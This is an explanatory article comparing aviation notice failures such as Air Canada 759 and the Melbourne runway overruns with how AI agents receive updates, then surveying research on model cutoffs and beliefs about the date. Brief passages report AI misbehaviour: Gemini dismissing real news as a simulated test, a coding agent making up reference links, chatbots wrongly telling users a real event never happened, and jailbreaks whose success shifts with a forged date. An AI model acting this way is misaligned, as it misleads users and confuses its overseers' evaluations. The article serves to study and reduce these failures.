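| After the end | Ask the owner for the rate | Otherwise the agent may return to an older belief |
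| Source | The tax office's announcement, with a link | Anthropic links to its own statement, where a reader can look for later news |
| Text | Charge 20 percent. The rise to 21 percent will probably start on 1 March. | Item E covers what the codes cannot express |
| Acknowledgement | Software records the notice number before the next invoice | The Erebus crew never received word of the new route, and nobody had to confirm that they had |

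The "After the end" field has no equivalent in a NOTAM. When a NOTAM lapses, the pilot goes back to the regular publications, which a national authority maintains. An agent has no such dependable source. If this notice disappeared on 28 February, the agent might fall back on the 20 percent it learned in training or the 21 percent in an old note, and either could be wrong in March. Asking the owner takes a few minutes, which is less time than it would take to correct a month of invoices.

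The acknowledgement is also an addition to the NOTAM format. It records that the notice reached the agent's context, though the agent could still ignore it. Software, rather than the model, should write this record and compare the dates, because a model may confirm a notice in its own words without applying it, and may be wrong about today's date. The source link helps the owner check where the information came from, but a forger can add a link too, so the notice needs protection against forgery.

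Notices alone would leave the bakery with the problem pilots had in January 2023. The operator's software should send a dated list of all valid notice numbers every morning, even if it is empty. This combines the NOTAM checklist with AIRAC's "nil" notification. If the list doesn't arrive, the agent can no longer assume that a lack of new notices means nothing has changed.

The three-month limit is useful here too. Once parliament confirms the new date, the owner should enter the dated rates in the invoicing software, remove the old sentence from the system prompt, and cancel the notice by number. The agent should then delete any copies of the notice from its notes. If the owner leaves the notice in place, the agent will have to read past one more old instruction each time it writes an invoice.

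## Notices that arrived and were not acted on

During the January 2023 outage, the FAA could not send pilots new notices. In most of the incidents below, by contrast, the crew had the relevant notice before departure but did not act on it.

### Air Canada 759 at San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 from Toronto with 140 people on board nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, published its findings in 2018. Most of the details here come from a summary by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group.

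The crew had clearance to land on runway 28R, which had a parallel runway, 28L, on its left and taxiway C on its right. Runway 28L was due to close at 23:00 for nine hours of construction work. According to Trescott's *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018), the crew's briefing papers had ten pages of notices, and the one about the closure was marked "NEW".

About a week after the incident, the captain told investigators that he had seen this notice. The first officer could not recall whether he had. In a later interview, the captain added that they had discussed the closure in Toronto but placed little emphasis on it, because they expected to land before it began. They reached the airport at 23:56, after it had begun. If the captain remembered correctly, the crew read the notice, had a sensible reason to give it little weight, and did not reconsider when that reason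 no longer held. The crew's recollections are the only evidence of this, because the cockpit recorder had overwritten the recording of the approach before the airline realised how serious the incident was.

Before the descent, the first officer also obtained the airport's recorded bulletin of weather and runway conditions, which included the closure. Both pilots remembered reviewing the bulletin, but neither could say whether he had seen the closure notice.

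The airport had switched off the lights on 28L and put a flashing X, 20.5 feet wide, at its threshold, according to an NTSB update quoted by Fortune (2017). The pilots expected two lit runways and planned to land on the one on the right. With 28L dark, the two lit strips were 28R and the taxiway, so they aimed for the taxiway. The airport's instrument landing signal would have shown them the error, but the crew had to enter its frequency by hand, which no other approach in the airline's A320 database required, and the first officer missed the step. A crew that landed four minutes earlier also thought the taxiway looked like a runway, but they were following guidance from their navigation equipment and landed on the correct runway.

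At 300 feet, the Air Canada crew saw lights across their path and asked the controller to confirm that they could land. He replied that nobody was on 28R but them. The runway was indeed empty, but the crew applied his answer to the taxiway they were approaching. Moments later, a pilot on the taxiway asked over the radio, "Where is that guy going?" The A320 passed over the first waiting aircraft at 100 feet and the second at 60 feet, its lowest point. By then its pilots had decided to climb away, and they passed over the third aircraft at 200 feet and the fourth at 250. Two seconds after they added power, the controller ordered them to go around.

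The NTSB concluded that the crew mistook the taxiway for the runway because they were unaware of the closure, which it attributed to their "ineffective review" of the notices before the flight and during the approach briefing. It listed fatigue and the airline's poor presentation of notices among the contributing factors. *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on two later incidents, quotes the NTSB's comments that pilots can miss relevant information when it is mixed with less relevant information, and that notices and recorded bulletins are not necessarily a reliable way to make sure pilots know about a closure. The NTSB recommended research into better presentation of notices and more visible closure markings. It also recommended a cockpit system that warns pilots when they are not lined up with a runway, whether or not they have read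 the notices.

### Two take-offs at Melbourne

In 2023, Melbourne Airport closed the far end of its 3,657-metre Runway 34 on some nights for resurfacing, which left 2,089 metres for take-off. On 7 September a Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 took off as though the whole runway were available, and on 18 September a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 did the same. Both left the ground beyond the temporary end and crossed the edge of the work area at about 23 and 15 feet, with workers present. Nobody was physically injured, though one worker reported a stress-related injury.

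Airliners often take off with reduced engine power on a long runway, which saves engine wear but uses more distance. Pilots calculate the power setting with a performance program, choosing the runway from a list. Both airlines' lists had separate entries for the full and the shortened runway 34, and both crews chose the full one. For the Malaysia Airlines flight, the program gave reduced power and a distance of 3,463 metres to accelerate and then stop in an emergency, when only 2,239 metres were available. The correct entry would have given full power and 2,047 metres. The Bamboo aircraft would also have had enough runway with the correct entry.

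In each cockpit, the pilots did this calculation separately and compared results. The results matched because everyone had started from the same false belief. Two AI models that check each other's work from the same outdated context have the same weakness.

The ATSB traced each channel that could have corrected the crews.

| Channel | What the crews had | Why it did not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
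| NOTAM | Malaysia Airlines: fifth of ten runway notices. Bamboo: sixth of 19 airport notices | Neither airline emphasised it. Malaysia Airlines put the abbreviation for "closed" in bold, but not the reduced length |
| Recorded bulletin | The shortened runway, current or upcoming, in every version they played | The pilots wrote down the weather and the runway in use. Their forms had no prompt for runway length |
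| Dispatcher's briefing | Malaysia Airlines: no remark. Bamboo: an email indicating no special notices | Both dispatchers had decided that the works did not restrict the flight |
| Company memos | Malaysia Airlines: a memo seven months old. Bamboo: a list covering 14 airports | The memos were not in the papers for the flight |
| Controllers | No mention of the length | Their procedures did not require one |
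| Signs and lights | A covered distance sign, and works lights about 2,500 metres away | Nobody had designed them to warn departing crews |

The two dispatchers, who prepared the flights' papers, came closest to preventing the overruns. Both had used the shortened runway in their calculations, found the aircraft light enough to depart, and so saw no restriction to report. They were right about the weight, but the shorter runway still required a different power setting, which the pilots calculated without the dispatchers' runway figure. The same thing can happen when one AI agent prepares work for another. If the first applies an update, finds that its own result doesn't change and passes on only that result, the second may go back to the old value. The first agent should also pass on the values it used.

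Timing misled the Bamboo crew much as it had the Air Canada crew. The runway notice took effect at 22:35, five minutes after their scheduled departure, and they told investigators that this may be why they first overlooked it. The aircraft then lost electrical power several times, and because of the delay, the crew skipped their usual second look at the notices. They received take-off clearance at 22:56.

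After the first overrun, the airport paused the works, sent every airline a safety alert describing the mistake, and asked for signed acknowledgements. Bamboo acknowledged the alert on 13 September, five days before its own crew made the same mistake in the second overrun. The airline had decided that its internal notice and runway data already covered the matter. The airport had also asked that controllers mention the shortened runway when clearing aircraft for take-off. By the airport's account, Airservices Australia, which employs the controllers, declined because the wording was not standard. Airservices told the ATSB that unexpected phrases might confuse foreign crews, but some controllers mentioned the length anyway.

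Up to 30 flights left each night while the runway was short, and the ATSB knew of no other overruns. If the airport shortened the runway every night of the scheduled periods, there were about 60 such nights and at most 1,900 departures, or roughly one overrun per 900 departures. More crews may have missed the notice than overran, since a lighter aircraft might have left the ground in time even with the wrong setting.

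### What a version letter proves

The recorded bulletin is called ATIS, for automatic terminal information service. An airport broadcasts it in a loop so that controllers do not have to read the same details to every aircraft. Each new version takes the next letter of the radio alphabet, so Papa follows Oscar. When pilots ask to taxi, they tell the controller the letter of the version they heard. If that version is current, the controller can leave out the recorded details.

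ICAO told the ATSB that under its rules, acknowledging a version of the airport's broadcast means that the crew has received and understood it. The ATSB found that stating the version's letter cannot prove this. The Bamboo crew said they had listened to versions November and Oscar. At 22:34 the airport began to broadcast Papa, the first version in which the reduced runway length was in operation. The crew gave no letter when they asked to taxi, and the ground controller did not ask for one. The tower controller knew about the earlier overrun and therefore asked the crew to confirm that they had "information Papa", but the aircraft was already on the runway. After a second call, a pilot answered, "information Papa copy". None of the crew had listened to it. Two of them later said they had realised the letter was new but expected a small change in wind or pressure. Another aircraft was also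 approaching to land behind them.

The controller's question included the letter of the current version, so the crew could confirm it without having listened to it. If the controller had asked which version they had, they would have had to say Oscar or listen to the current recording. But reporting the letter truthfully would not have helped the Malaysia Airlines crew, who had played the current version and missed the runway length in it. At Manchester in 2003, a copilot confirmed receipt of the recording after copying down only the weather, and his aircraft took off towards a maintenance vehicle on a shortened runway.

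A read-back, in which the pilot repeats the content of a message, is stronger evidence than a letter. The table compares several kinds of confirmation with what an agent might do after notice SUP 0012/26 gives a supplier's new bank account.

| What the crew does | What it proves | An agent's equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a letter that the controller has just said | They heard the controller | Replies "noted" to SUP 0012/26 |
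| Gives the current letter unprompted | They probably obtained that version | Gives the latest notice number unprompted |
| Reads back "2,089 metres" | They heard the length | Repeats the new account number |
| Sets the power and flaps for 2,089 metres | They used the length | Pays into the new account |

Since 2011, US controllers have added the word "shortened" after the runway number in take-off clearances. In a 2012 article that the ATSB quotes, an adviser on airport construction reported that pilots often responded by asking which end was closed and by how much. Some said they had not known about the change until they heard the word. These are anecdotes without a count, but they show that notices and recordings had failed to inform some crews and that the controller's wording did so in time.

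Australia has adopted a similar rule. By April 2026, according to Australian Flying, Airservices had told controllers to mention a reduced runway length to each crew, with the taxi instruction for departures and on first contact with the tower for arrivals. The recording now also gives the number of the relevant NOTAM. The ATSB's *Assurance of receipt of essential aerodrome information (Airservices Australia)* describes an earlier draft that would have started the warning with "caution" and made the distances compulsory. The version that Australian Flying quotes gives no distance, so a pilot who wants the figure has to look it up in the list of notices. The ATSB also asked ICAO to review its international rule. In its *Safety Recommendation* reply, ICAO accepted that there "may be merit" in a change and referred the matter to a technical panel.

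### Why crews miss notices

ICAO attributes much of the problem to the number of notices. According to its page on its 2021 campaign against outdated notices, publishers issued more than 1.7 million NOTAMs in 2020, and about 35,000 were active on any given day. FlightGlobal reported that the yearly number had risen sevenfold in two decades. The briefing for one long-haul flight can contain 1,500 notices, according to an ICAO campaign leaflet.

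On 1 December 2020, 7,079 active notices, about a fifth of the total, were older than the three-month limit. Nearly half of these had been active for over a year. The true number of old notices was higher, because some publishers replace the same notice repeatedly, sometimes for years, and ICAO's counting tool treats each replacement as new.

ICAO later reported that the campaign had cut the number of notices in circulation by 30 percent, but that figure probably refers to outdated notices alone. Halfway through the campaign, Pufahl, an ICAO official, reported in *Working together to eliminate old NOTAM* (2021) that the total had grown by 3,861, or 11.5 percent, since January, while the number of outdated notices had fallen by 7.3 percent. These figures imply about 37,400 active notices in June, of which some 5,900 were outdated. To bring the total 30 percent below January's, publishers would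 have had to remove about 14,000 notices in six months, more than twice the number of outdated ones.

Newer worldwide counts are harder to find, but the problem persists. In November 2025 the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warned in its *NOTAM Reporting Guidance* (2025) of growing risks from excessive, unclear and outdated notices and asked pilots to report them. An ICAO (2026) paper for a May 2026 meeting of an Asia-Pacific group still lists regular sampling of long-lived notices among the group's tasks.

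At Melbourne, though, the ranking of the notices mattered more than their volume or the coded language that pilots often criticise. Neither airline's list put the notice about a runway that had lost 43 percent of its length above one about a closed taxiway. The crews had ten and 19 notices for the airport, and the ATSB judged that reading them all would not have been onerous. The runway notice was clearly worded, with few abbreviations, and one of the Malaysia Airlines pilots agreed.

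The time between reading a notice and needing it also mattered. The Air Canada pilots had reported for duty about ten hours before they needed to know about the closure. In 2007, the crew of an Emirates-registered Boeing 777 had read that the runway at Auckland was sometimes shortened, but landed while its full length was temporarily available. They later took off as though the full length were still available and cleared the work vehicles by about 28 metres. That day's recorded bulletin included the phrase "normal operations", which did not refer to the runway length.

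Two other cases need different remedies. At Denver in 2001, a system failure affected the availability of a closure notice, and a controller cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from the closed runway. Better ranking cannot help when a notice is missing from the list. At Taipei's international airport in October 2000, the crew of Singapore Airlines flight 006 knew that runway 05R was partly closed and open only for taxiing. In bad weather they turned onto it by mistake, believing they were on 05L, and hit construction equipment, killing 83 of the 179 people on board. The crew's belief about the closure was correct, but they applied it to the wrong place. According to the ATSB's summary, the airport had put no closure marking at the entrance to 05R, where it could have shown the crew which runway they were on.

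### Sorting notices with language models

A program that could interpret notices could put the important ones first. Researchers in Beijing have built two collections of labelled notices to train and test language models for this. *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,347 notices issued worldwide in 2024, covering 1,484 airports. Two flight dispatchers labelled the notices independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two scored 0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The dispatchers recorded what a notice meant even where the text only implied it, so they entered "Closed" if technical wording amounted to a closure.

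Some notices contain important details that no predefined field covers, such as snow or a limit on one type of aircraft. To handle these, Liu and colleagues use several language-model agents, some of which propose new fields while others criticise the proposals. An expert marked such details in 500 notices so that researchers can test how many a system finds.

*NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 labelled notices to measure how accurately models turn a notice into a structured record. An answer counts as correct only if every field matches the experts' record. The method uses a small open model of seven billion parameters. Software looks up the airport's facilities and adds them to the notice, because a notice that an airport has closed may not name the runways that close with it. The model then trains on its own correct answers and on pairs of right and wrong ones.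 When it processes a notice, it reads five rewordings and takes the most common result.

| Model | Runways | Taxiways | Areas | Lights | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model before training | 44.6% | 49.2% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 45.8% |
| Small model with the full method | 83.6% | 86.8% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 91.4% | 85.1% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 72.5% | 82.8% |

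The small model's average fell to 74.0 percent without the facility lookup and to 72.1 percent without the rewordings. The two large models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current large models would probably score higher.

The score of 83.6 percent on runways counts a wrong aircraft type as an error, so it does not mean that the model missed one closure in six. An airline would most need to know how many mistakes would hide a closure, and the scores do not separate those from harmless ones. Under the published instructions for runway notices, the model must also treat a partial closure as a full one, and the record has no field for the length that remains. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have omitted the 2,089 metres in the Melbourne notice. A crew who could see other aircraft using the runway might then have dismissed the record as wrong.

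Reading notices correctly is also only part of the job. To filter them, a program must decide which ones a particular flight can do without, and a mistake there removes the notice altogether. Let *d* be the chance that a crew finds a critical notice in the full list, *s* the chance that they find it in a shortened list that still contains it, and *h* the chance that the filter hides it. The filter helps only if (1 − *h*) · *s* is greater than *d*, which means

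*h* < 1 − *d* / *s*

Suppose crews find 80 percent of critical notices in the full list and 95 percent of those in the short one. The filter can then hide up to about 16 percent of critical notices before crews miss more of them than they would with the full list. If crews already find 99.9 percent in the full list, the filter must hide fewer than one in a thousand to be of any help, even if crews never miss anything in the short list. The Melbourne overruns suggest that crews there did nearly that well with the full list, although the recorded bulletin may have helped some of them. Ranking is safer than filtering, because crews can still find a notice that the program ranks too low.

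### Giving an agent a list of updates

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent starts each morning with 40 updates from suppliers, the bank and the tax office. Today, one of them contains the flour supplier's new bank account number, and the agent will pay that supplier this afternoon.

The operator's software should rank updates by the action the agent is about to take. When the agent plans the payment, updates about that supplier and the bank's payment interface come first, ordered by how much harm ignoring them could do. The new account therefore ranks above the supplier's new opening hours. The other updates stay lower in the list, so a ranking error doesn't remove any of them. The software should also compare each update's effective date with the time of the action, and do so again if the action is delayed. Otherwise, an agent that rules out the January tax rate while preparing a December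 invoice may still ignore it when the invoice goes out on 2 January.

The software should also show the update at the step it affects. The new account is one of 40 items in the morning list, and the agent may process hundreds of pages before it pays anyone. If the payment tool returns the update as soon as the agent enters the supplier's name, the update serves the same purpose as the word "shortened" in a take-off clearance. Better still, the operator can remove the old account from the tool. At Melbourne, the performance programs offered the full-length runway throughout the works. If the airlines had disabled that entry during the hours the notice covered, the crews could not have chosen it by habit.

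Finally, the operator should test whether a notice changes what the agent does. Like a version letter, the acknowledgement in the model notice for the tax delay proves only receipt, and some models find an update but still act on the old fact. A better test is to run the same task many times in a sandbox, half with the notice and half without, and compare the actions. If the agent acknowledges the notice in all 100 runs that include it but pays the new account in only 93, counting acknowledgements would miss the seven wrong payments.

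The test notice must require something the agent would not otherwise do. The notice about the delayed tax rise is a poor choice, because an agent that ignores every notice and relies on its trained-in knowledge will also charge 20 percent. A changed account number is better, since the agent can get it only from the notice. The operator should vary whether the notice comes first, in the middle or last among the 40, and include runs in which the payment is delayed until after the notice's effective date. Some runs should contain only a notice about a different supplier with a similar name, and in those the flour payment should go to the same account as before.

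## What a model takes today's date to be

An agent needs today's date to tell whether a price list marked "valid until 30 November" still applies, and to work out how old its own notes are. Pilots can check the times in a NOTAM, which are given in UTC, against a clock. A language model has no clock, so unless the surrounding software supplies the date, it can only guess the date from its training.

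That guess is usually too early. Suppose the bakery's agent last confirmed a supplier's minimum order on 5 March 2026 and today is 5 December, but the model assumes it is still early June, near its knowledge cutoff. It will treat a nine-month-old belief as three months old, and a note from October would appear to be dated in the future. If minimum orders change once a year on average, the chance that this one is stale is 53 percent, but only 22 percent when calculated from the model's assumed date, so the agent has less reason to look the figure up.

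A model's guess at today's date is close to the dates of its training data because people write from the standpoint of their own time. An article from 2023 puts 2019 in the past tense and 2027 in the future tense, and a model trained on millions of such articles learns where the past tense gives way to the future. A newer release doesn't always guess a later date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper on a physics olympiad, points out that developers often build several releases on one round of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, thirteen months earlier.

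### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

An operator can look up the cutoff a developer states, ask the model, or test what the model knows. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *LLMLagBench*. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They hand-picked 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict before the event, or about seven for each week. A typical question is when the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo, which a model can answer without any news.

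Each model answers every question and is instructed to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). An algorithm then orders the scores by date and looks for points where the average changes abruptly. It can find several, which is useful if a developer trained the model in stages. The researchers count refusals separately, because a model may decline to discuss events that were in its training data.

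| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| xAI's Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

All three models gave cutoffs at least nine months earlier than their developers did. Most of a model's training text predates it and describes older models, so it has little evidence of its own cutoff. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating a date that people often gave as a chatbot's cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may also have trained it to be overcautious about its knowledge.

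Stated and measured cutoffs differ because a developer may give the end of the training data, while the test detects where the model's knowledge becomes sparse. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that the earlier drop marks the end of a first training phase. But scores for more than a dozen tested models, from nine companies, drop in that same month, and it seems unlikely that all nine companies ended a training phase then. A change in the questions, or in the web text available to all of them, is at least as plausible an explanation, so the later drop is the better guide to a model's cutoff.

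The models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their last drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of these questions and Grok-4 77 percent, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 percent and got most of the rest wrong. The scoring model may also count a stale belief as a good answer. For example, when asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model may reply that he is still alive as of 2025, though he died in March of that year.

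### Verb tense and the direct question

A model's cutoff describes what it knows, but the model may take the present to be a different year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

One test never asks for the year. The researchers give a model the words "In 2027 there" and read off the probabilities of the next word. If "was" or "were" is more likely, the model is treating 2027 as past. They repeat this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050, and define the model's current year as the first year *y* for which

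P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

The other test asks for the current year in ten different wordings and averages the answers.

The tense test gave dates that were on average about 10 months from the end of the training data in 13 base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned into assistants. The year it gave matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. An older method, which measures how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years on average.

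The researchers could trace where this "now" comes from in OLMo 2, because its developer publishes the training data. In the data for the second stage of pre-training, sentences that begin "In [year] there" switch from past to present or future tense at 2024. The larger of the two OLMo models they tested also switched at 2024.

A model's direct answer about what year it is comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo model's answers to the ten wordings of the question averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, the model always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the model answered 2223.

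The two notions of "now" agree in ordinary use but have different origins, and the researchers found different mechanisms behind them inside the model. Every method they then tried for moving both to a new year at once, using versions of the smaller OLMo model, failed.

| Method | Direct answer | Verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the year in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.7% |
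| Fine-tune on text with every year shifted | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one of eight |
| Edit the weights that affect the direct answer | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Edit the weights that affect tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

The 94.6 percent figure is for a version that the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. A version without that training gave the right year only 50.7 percent of the time. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 even as the year in the prompt ranged from 1900 to 2250.

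Newer models did better, but not consistently. With a year in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B always answered the direct question correctly and used the matching tense for 53.3 percent of target years. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also always answered the direct question correctly, but used the matching tense for only 1.1 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5-27B, scored 29.6 percent on the direct question and 25.6 percent on tense.

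These results don't show that an agent will act on the wrong date after its operator has supplied the right one. The tense test measures the next word after a short phrase. An agent that checks whether a price list has expired compares two written dates, which is closer to the direct question. The older "now" is more likely to matter when nobody mentions the date. An agent might write to a customer that a tax "will rise" on a day that has already passed, or add last year's date to a web search. The researchers did not test such tasks. They used small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

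In a smaller experiment from the same study, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4 percent of the time, and a real but older one 81 percent of the time. A model can therefore take the current year to be 2023 and still hold facts from years earlier, and telling it today's date won't update them.

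### The date as a hidden variable in tests

Software often adds the date to a prompt without anyone choosing this. Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads. Some templates take the date from the computer's clock, so the prompt for the same test changes slightly each day.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They used four standard tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and following instructions, whose correct answers don't depend on the date. They removed the randomness from the models' output, and repeating a test with the same date then reproduced every answer exactly. Any difference between two runs therefore came from the date.

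The study compared nine dates, mostly chosen at random from 2024 to 2026. Switching from one date to another changed a median of 6.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of these changes cancelled out. The share of answers that changed this way ranged from 2.7 percent for a Mistral model to 15.9 percent for SmolLM3.

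Moving the date by one day still changed 4.3 percent of answers, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes together. Much of the effect may have little to do with the meaning of the date, since almost any small disturbance can change an answer when the options were nearly tied. The researchers varied only the date in the prompt and, in some templates, the cutoff line, and they don't claim that the date is unusually disruptive. But the date changes by itself, and testers rarely record it. None of the 11 evaluation programs the researchers examined fixes the date by default. Of 16 published papers that used models with such templates, 13 named the graphics processor and none gave the date.

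Dates far from the present can lower scores more. The researchers searched for harmful dates and found one in the year 3846 that cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on general knowledge by 36.5 points. The two Llama models often refused to answer when given such dates, sometimes on the grounds that the year was long after their cutoff. An attacker could exploit this by forging the date. An ordinary clock fault is less serious, since setting the clock to 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000 moved scores by at most about six points in either direction.

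The date also affects safety tests. The researchers took 786 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B on one date. On other plausible dates, between 15 and 32 percent of them failed. A tester who reruns an old jailbreak and sees it fail could conclude that a developer had fixed the weakness, when only the date had changed.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date during a test and recording it with the results. This applies to the sandbox test for notices, which compares runs with and without a supplier's new account number. If the operator runs one half on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a few runs in every hundred may differ because of the date alone. The operator should use the same date for both halves, then repeat the whole test on other dates. For the tax rise, 31 December and 1 January are the obvious choices, because the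 agent should charge a different rate on each. The files in the sandbox need matching dates too, or the agent may find a note dated in the future.

In real use, the date an agent is given has to be correct throughout the task. If an agent starts on Monday and works until Thursday, its prompt will still give Monday's date unless the software updates it. Adding the current date and time to every tool result solves this.

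### Gemini 3's disbelief

Some models have rejected the correct date when someone supplied it. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model did not accept this until it could check with a search tool, and then wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that other users replied with similar stories.

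Search results did not always correct a model's belief about the date. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, Kaufman collected passages from the reasoning that Gemini displays before it answers. In one, Kaufman had asked about the US vice president hosting a broadcast from the White House. Gemini found news reports of the broadcast but described them as "almost certainly simulated", part of a test of how it handled invented events. It treated the date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. Kaufman found that Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable, but that it used a lot of time and text to reach them.

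*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same habit when the model is used for editing. Its author writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, and the model's reasoning treated a draft about recent events as "a purely fictional scenario".

Users also reported mistakes that reached the finished work. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that offered to add references to a website, made up the links, and then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user named raoul showed Gemini a log with a 2026 date, and the model took the date for a bug. In that situation, an agent with permission to edit files could replace a correct date with a wrong one. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* contains similar complaints about the previous generation.

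These reports show that the problem occurred but not how often. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test that measures its frequency. The team gives a model 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and counts how often its reasoning or answer expresses doubt that the year is really 2026.

To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the example answers. The model doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from other companies' models. Most of the disbelief therefore came from the example answers. Old pre-training data can't be the whole explanation, because the base model was the same each time.

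For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the competing answers mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the disbelief, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed it. To get rid of the disbelief, a developer may therefore have to supply examples of a model handling the date well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later release than the model Karpathy tried, still had the problem in this test. Google DeepMind did not test Gemini 3.5 or Gemini 4, so the results don't show whether the newest models have it too. They could have inherited it if Google trained them on answers from earlier Gemini models. More recent training data could also hide the problem. For example, a model with training data up to March 2026 might not show the problem when given a document from that January.

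Before choosing a model, an operator can run a small version of the test with documents dated after the model's cutoff. The operator should read the model's reasoning, if the developer shows it, as well as the answer. For the bakery, the 29 December notice about the delayed tax rise would be a good test document. If the agent's output describes the notice as hypothetical, the agent may treat other unfamiliar facts the same way.

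Software can also do the date arithmetic before the model sees a note. For the supplier's minimum order, it could add "last confirmed 275 days ago" whenever the agent retrieves the figure. The agent then has the figure's correct age even if the model still assumes the month is June.

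## Deciding when a belief needs checking

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded the country and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen", and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

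In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that Claude and Google's service had not made this mistake. The event was hours old, so their information about it could only have come from a web search.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when the center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, the chatbot searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search. It called this a "product defect" because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT makes that choice.

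OpenAI may have made a quick fix in between, as Marcus suspected when he got correct answers a couple of hours after Wired's test. But a fix that fast must also have left the model's weights alone, so it would support the center's diagnosis. Perplexity's explanation also supports it. Its spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which, according to CJR, led it to use less computing power on the answer. Wired was right that the trained-in knowledge was bound to be out of date. Operators can't do much about that, but they can change the rule for when to look something up.

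### Search routing

Developers call this decision "routing." AI companies don't publish their routing rules, but researchers can compare how their models behave. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and counted how often each one searched. They then reran the prompts that had led to a search, with search turned off. A language model graded the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

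| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Same prompts without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
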